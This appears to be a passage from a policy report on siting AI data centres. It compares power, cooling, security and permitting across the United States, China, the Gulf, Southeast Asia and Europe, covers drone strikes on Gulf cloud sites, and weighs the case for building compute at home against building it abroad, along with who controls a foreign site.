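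The fourth step depends on the alternative. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces during the Cold War because both feared an unchecked rival more than inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect that an attack or near miss involving AI could change governments' views quickly, which seems plausible and weakens the claim of "never". But fear can produce an agreement within months, while the devices to check it may take years, so a government that waits for a crisis would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever the other side chose to declare.

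Sovereignty is a separate objection, and I think it is stronger against some mechanisms than others. Ansari doubts that governments would accept a remote off-switch controlled by another country, and the IAEA has no power to switch off a reactor. Counting chips gives the inspecting state no such power. Two rivals could begin by counting chips at a few civilian sites and running a small trial of shared sensors on chips that hold nothing secret. Each side could then attack the sensors and see what leaked, which would test the second step of the argument before either had to risk its secrets.

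## Choosing a site: how the limits combine in different countries

A developer installing a gigawatt of AI servers has to weigh all these limits at once, and one site is rarely the best on every limit. Finland has a cool climate, but its transmission lines are congested. The Gulf states can build power stations quickly but are within range of Iranian drones.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how much several of the limits would reduce the value of an AI data centre. The study, for the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life.

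| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year later | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers | $172 million |
| A hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay appears to cost less here than the $2.1 billion a year calculated earlier because the Carnegie model assumes that the chips arrive near the end of construction, so a delay mostly postpones income. The earlier figure was for a site whose owner had already bought the chips. In both cases, delay costs far more than heat.

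Heat matters more where the grid connection has a fixed size. Suppose a developer can get 1 GW of grid power in either Jakarta or Hamina, Finland. At the average PUEs that AWS and Google report there, the connection would supply about 775 MW of servers in Jakarta and 909 MW in Hamina. If the Jakarta site opened a year earlier, the Hamina site would not catch up in total work done until almost seven years after the Jakarta site opened. Owners usually replace AI servers after three to six years, so a one-year head start is worth more than the cooler climate.

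### Five places compared

The table gives one recent fact for each limit in each place. Times run from approval to the first working chips, except in Malaysia, where the figure is the wait for a grid connection.

| Place | Power and time | Heat | Security of site and supply | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 24 months | Google averages a PUE of 1.09 in Nevada | NIST's guidance for AI sites is still a draft | WHQR reports a nine-month halt to large sites in Durham County |
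| China | Energy Connects calls grid connection "a non-issue" | Epoch AI finds dense cooling for 286 MW at Horinger | Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock of foreign memory to run out in 2026 | Il Sole 24 Ore reports power subsidies only for sites with domestic chips |
| Gulf states | Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months in the UAE, before the war | AWS averages 1.25 in the UAE | Brookings reports drone damage to three AWS sites | BIS requires licences for advanced chips, except between approved companies |
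| Southeast Asia | Phillips-Robins and colleagues give under three years in Malaysia | AWS averages 1.29 in Jakarta | BIS sees a raised risk of chip diversion | The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make sites declare their GPUs |
| Nordic countries and wider EU | Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 42 months in Germany | Google averages 1.10 in Finland | Brookings warns that even allies may have legal powers to demand data | Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit Finland with handling permits in parallel |

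The estimates in months start only when a project has its main permits and a plan for its power, so they leave out the earlier stage, when local opposition stops many American projects. Fast American projects depend on developers being able to choose a state where data centres are welcome. At Abilene, the developers received their first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and the first phase was running about 16 months after construction began. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have since proposed bills to block new data centres, so developers may have fewer states to choose from.

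China is short of chips, but not of power or permission. Malaysia connects data centres faster than Northern Virginia does, but the US chip rules from November favour buyers headquartered in the United States, so they affect which companies can build there.

The EU's main problem is how long it takes to get sites built. In June 2025, the month the first Nvidia chips reached Abilene, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for up to five sites of about 100,000 chips each. A year later, nobody had started building any of them. Finland does better than Germany because it handles permits in parallel and has surplus wind power.

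Customers can matter more than any of these differences. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, while the UAE's advantage over the United States was 3.5% before the war. A company may therefore accept a slow or hot location if its customers' countries require local processing.

### The Gulf before and after March 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest AI site outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 would lead a group of mostly American partners. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster planned with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.

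The UAE does not have that much electricity to spare. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the country used about 173 TWh in 2025, including 3 TWh for its data centres. At full load, Stargate's first gigawatt would use nearly three times as much as all those data centres did, and the whole campus would use a quarter as much as the country did that year.

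The UAE's advantage is that state companies plan the power stations, the lines and much of the demand together. One project combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027. It costs $6.1 billion, about an eighth of the price of the data centre it could supply. Data centres cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report. Another state project is a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres.

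The UAE depended on the US government for access to chips. To get them, it cut its AI ties with China and agreed to invest in American sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The sites' guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not drones.

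AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep running if one zone fails. Iranian drone strikes put two of the UAE's three zones out of action at once and disrupted several large banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. All the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, which is enough separation to protect against a fire or a local power cut but offers little protection against drones that can cross the Gulf.

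In September AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Six months after the strikes, more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored only five in each place, Hindustan Times reported. Iran said in July that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*), but the region's outage does not confirm this because it began in April.

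These were cloud sites, and the loss at an AI campus would be different. Its owner could keep copies of the model weights on a few hard drives in another country, but could not quickly replace tens of billions of dollars of chips. A campus is also a larger target. The Abu Dhabi site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a possible target in a video.

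Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE is now likely to replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists the defences under discussion, including interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls for the most sensitive data.

Spreading compute across several sites limits the damage from a single strike but takes more equipment. A 1 GW campus could run on five 200 MW transformers with a sixth as a spare, for a total of 1.2 GW. Ten separate 100 MW sites would each need a 100 MW transformer and a spare, for a total of 2 GW, and transformers are already slow to arrive. Dispersal also suits inference better than large training runs, whose chips need to be close together.

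The evidence on delays is mixed. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) quotes an executive at Khazna, the company building the campus, who said in August that the conflict had not delayed the work, because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already on site. It adds that Khazna's existing data centres kept running throughout. The executive has an interest in reporting progress, however, because Khazna has capacity to sell. In September, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had still not signed a lease, and in late October The National reported that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

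Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might affect the UAE's lead. With a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year, a UAE site would be worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a one-year delay, 20% higher construction costs and insurance at 1%, it would be worth 7.8% less, and the UAE would fall from first place to sixth of ten.

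The assumed cost of insurance may be too low. The study cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose 19-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for each $100 million insured. At that rate, insuring a whole $50 billion site would cost $2.5 billion, compared with $500 million at 1%. Prices at the outbreak of a war may not last, and an owner might insure only part of the site, but the difference is large enough to change the ranking.

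Some companies are still building, including Microsoft, which has a 200 MW data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and 12 days later the Saudi state company Humain announced an expanded deal with Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives its size as up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs, though the larger part still needs final agreements. The full 84 MW would be less than a tenth of Stargate's first phase.

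In the Gulf, money and planning can handle the energy and heat problems, but the supply of chips depends on the US government, and the safety of the site depends partly on Iran.

### The argument for keeping frontier compute at home

In May 2025, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, compared with 14% in China and under 5% in the EU. These shares may have shifted because much of today's capacity has opened since then, but the sites that lead Epoch AI's recent rankings are American.

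When the largest clusters had about 100,000 accelerators each, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in detail for keeping them in the United States. Combined with the risks that Brookings describes, the argument has four premises: model weights are safer at home, foreign law weakens American oversight, foreign supply may fail in a crisis, and the United States can build enough capacity itself.

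**Control of the weights.** IFP argues that American intelligence agencies have more resources than comparable organisations, and the authority to respond to attacks on sites in the United States. This is an advantage against a host government that might seize the servers, the threat that confidential computing handles worst. It matters less against a hacker on the network or an employee who copies files. IFP says that spending on new power will achieve little if new sites have the same security gaps as existing ones. A well-protected site in Finland could therefore be safer than a poorly protected one in Texas.

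Training models at home and running them abroad still sends the weights abroad, because a chip needs them to answer a question. A company that wants to keep the weights at home has to serve foreign users from there. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 km from Virginia, so a signal takes at least 110 milliseconds to make the round trip. This delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer, but it would matter for live translation or industrial robots.

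If a powerful model is trained abroad, the US government has less say over how the developer builds it and who may use it. The host country may also have legal powers to alter the site's operations, according to Brookings. The United States can set conditions when it licenses the chips, as it did in the UAE, but these are harder to enforce than domestic law because American inspectors need the host's permission to enter.

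**Supply in a crisis.** Brookings compares relying on foreign AI sites in the future to relying on Taiwan for advanced chips today, though it doubts that AI sites will ever be as concentrated. A host could threaten to cut off a site during a dispute, and moving a campus would take years. The strikes on AWS sites are the best evidence that compute abroad can be lost in a crisis, although an enemy of the host caused that loss. Domestic sites fail too, as when many data centres disconnected from the PJM grid in July, but a disconnected data centre still has its building and chips.

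The weakest premise is that the United States can build enough capacity at home, and IFP knew this. It estimated that AI data centres worldwide could need more than 130 GW of extra power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. On that trend, most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. IFP proposed on-site power, first from existing nuclear plants and gas turbines, and later from small reactors and geothermal wells.

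The forecast now looks too pessimistic. The United States installed nearly 40 GW of solar panels in 2024, which produce about 10 GW on average. But the remedy, on-site gas power, has run into limits of its own. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but will struggle at several gigawatts, the scale of the 5 GW clusters IFP wanted.

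The first three premises are most persuasive for the few sites that train the most valuable models or do research with them. They give much less reason to keep ordinary inference in the home country, since it may use older models or models whose weights are already public.

### The argument for building abroad

Supporters of building abroad say that it brings power sooner, ties allies to American technology and keeps rivals out.

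The Carnegie model gives only limited support to the first claim. Of its ten countries, only the UAE ranked ahead of the United States before the war, with Finland, Canada and India next after the United States. An average allied site is no faster than an average American one, so the case for allied sites depends on how much American projects slow down once the easiest locations are full. If they took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth place.

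Building abroad also adds compute only if the chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of power. As long as memory supply limits the number of AI servers, a rack sent to Abu Dhabi may mean one fewer in Texas. Total compute would then stay the same, but the United States would have less control over some of it.

The argument for including allies in American plans is that they can otherwise make their own arrangements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that France and the UAE are already planning a joint AI data centre project worth more than $30 billion. They propose a loose coalition of democracies that would speed up approvals for each other's investments and perhaps get preferential access to American chips. However, these ties give both sides leverage, since a host country that earns a great deal from an American campus can also threaten to close it.

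They are much warier of the Gulf than of democratic allies, citing Gulf governments' close links to China, their interest in AI surveillance and the danger of war. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity, since the six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, compared with about 4,300 TWh in the United States.

Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so it has few chips to spare for a gigawatt campus abroad. This weakens the argument that Chinese companies will build a country's AI sites if American companies do not, though the argument will become stronger if Chinese output grows. The United States can already get concessions in return for its chips. The UAE, for example, gave up AI ties with China to get them.

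Of the two main studies, the Carnegie model calculates a site's value to its owner but doesn't account for stolen weights or a host's leverage. Brookings lists those dangers but has not yet estimated how likely they are. It plans to do so in further papers, funded by the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres abroad. Until somebody combines the two approaches, a government can roughly estimate a foreign site's earnings but not its risks.

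### Who controls a site?

Governments that attract AI data centres often say they want sovereignty over AI. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what the systems are doing, make decisions about them and carry those decisions out within the limits of the available power, cooling and networks. Operational sovereignty is a matter of degree, because every country accepts some dependence on others.

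Owning the building provides only part of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run. Its chips would come from abroad, and the models would fall behind without regular updates from their developers.

The Abu Dhabi campus is a useful test because the state is heavily involved. Emirati companies control the land, buildings and electricity. Nvidia supplies the chips under American licences, and the main planned tenant, OpenAI, would control its own models.

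The operator can measure power and heat, but it cannot see what tenants are running if they use confidential computing. If Nvidia treats the Emirati operators as neoclouds and requires them to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, it may see more than the host would like.

The UAE can choose where to build and how to defend the sites, but its choice of customers is limited because the American remote access rule restricts large rentals by Chinese companies.

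The UAE could switch the campus off in minutes, but keeping it useful without American help would be much harder. If Washington stopped new chip sales, the installed chips would keep working, but after three years they would do only about 40% as much work per watt as the newest ones at the present pace of improvement.

Owning the site lets the UAE stop the work but not continue it indefinitely. The UAE would have more leverage than the United States in a dispute that lasted a week, but less in one that lasted several years. Saudi Arabia's position is similar. Of the 84 MW in Humain's new plan, 50 MW are for an American client.

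Cruzes describes sovereignty as operating without "excessive reliance" on outsiders but does not say how much is excessive. A stricter standard would disqualify even the United States, which depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and imports most of its large transformers, many with critical parts from China. A more informative measure is how soon a site would stop if each supplier withdrew. Losing electricity would matter within minutes, losing software updates within months and losing access to new chips within years.

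Replacing American models with Chinese ones would mean depending on a different government. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would require an export licence to run one of the country's most advanced models on infrastructure abroad, unless the model is already public, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Sites abroad that Chinese companies build and run could qualify for automatic approval, so an Emirati-owned data centre might have to wait for Beijing's permission when a Chinese-owned one in the same country would not.
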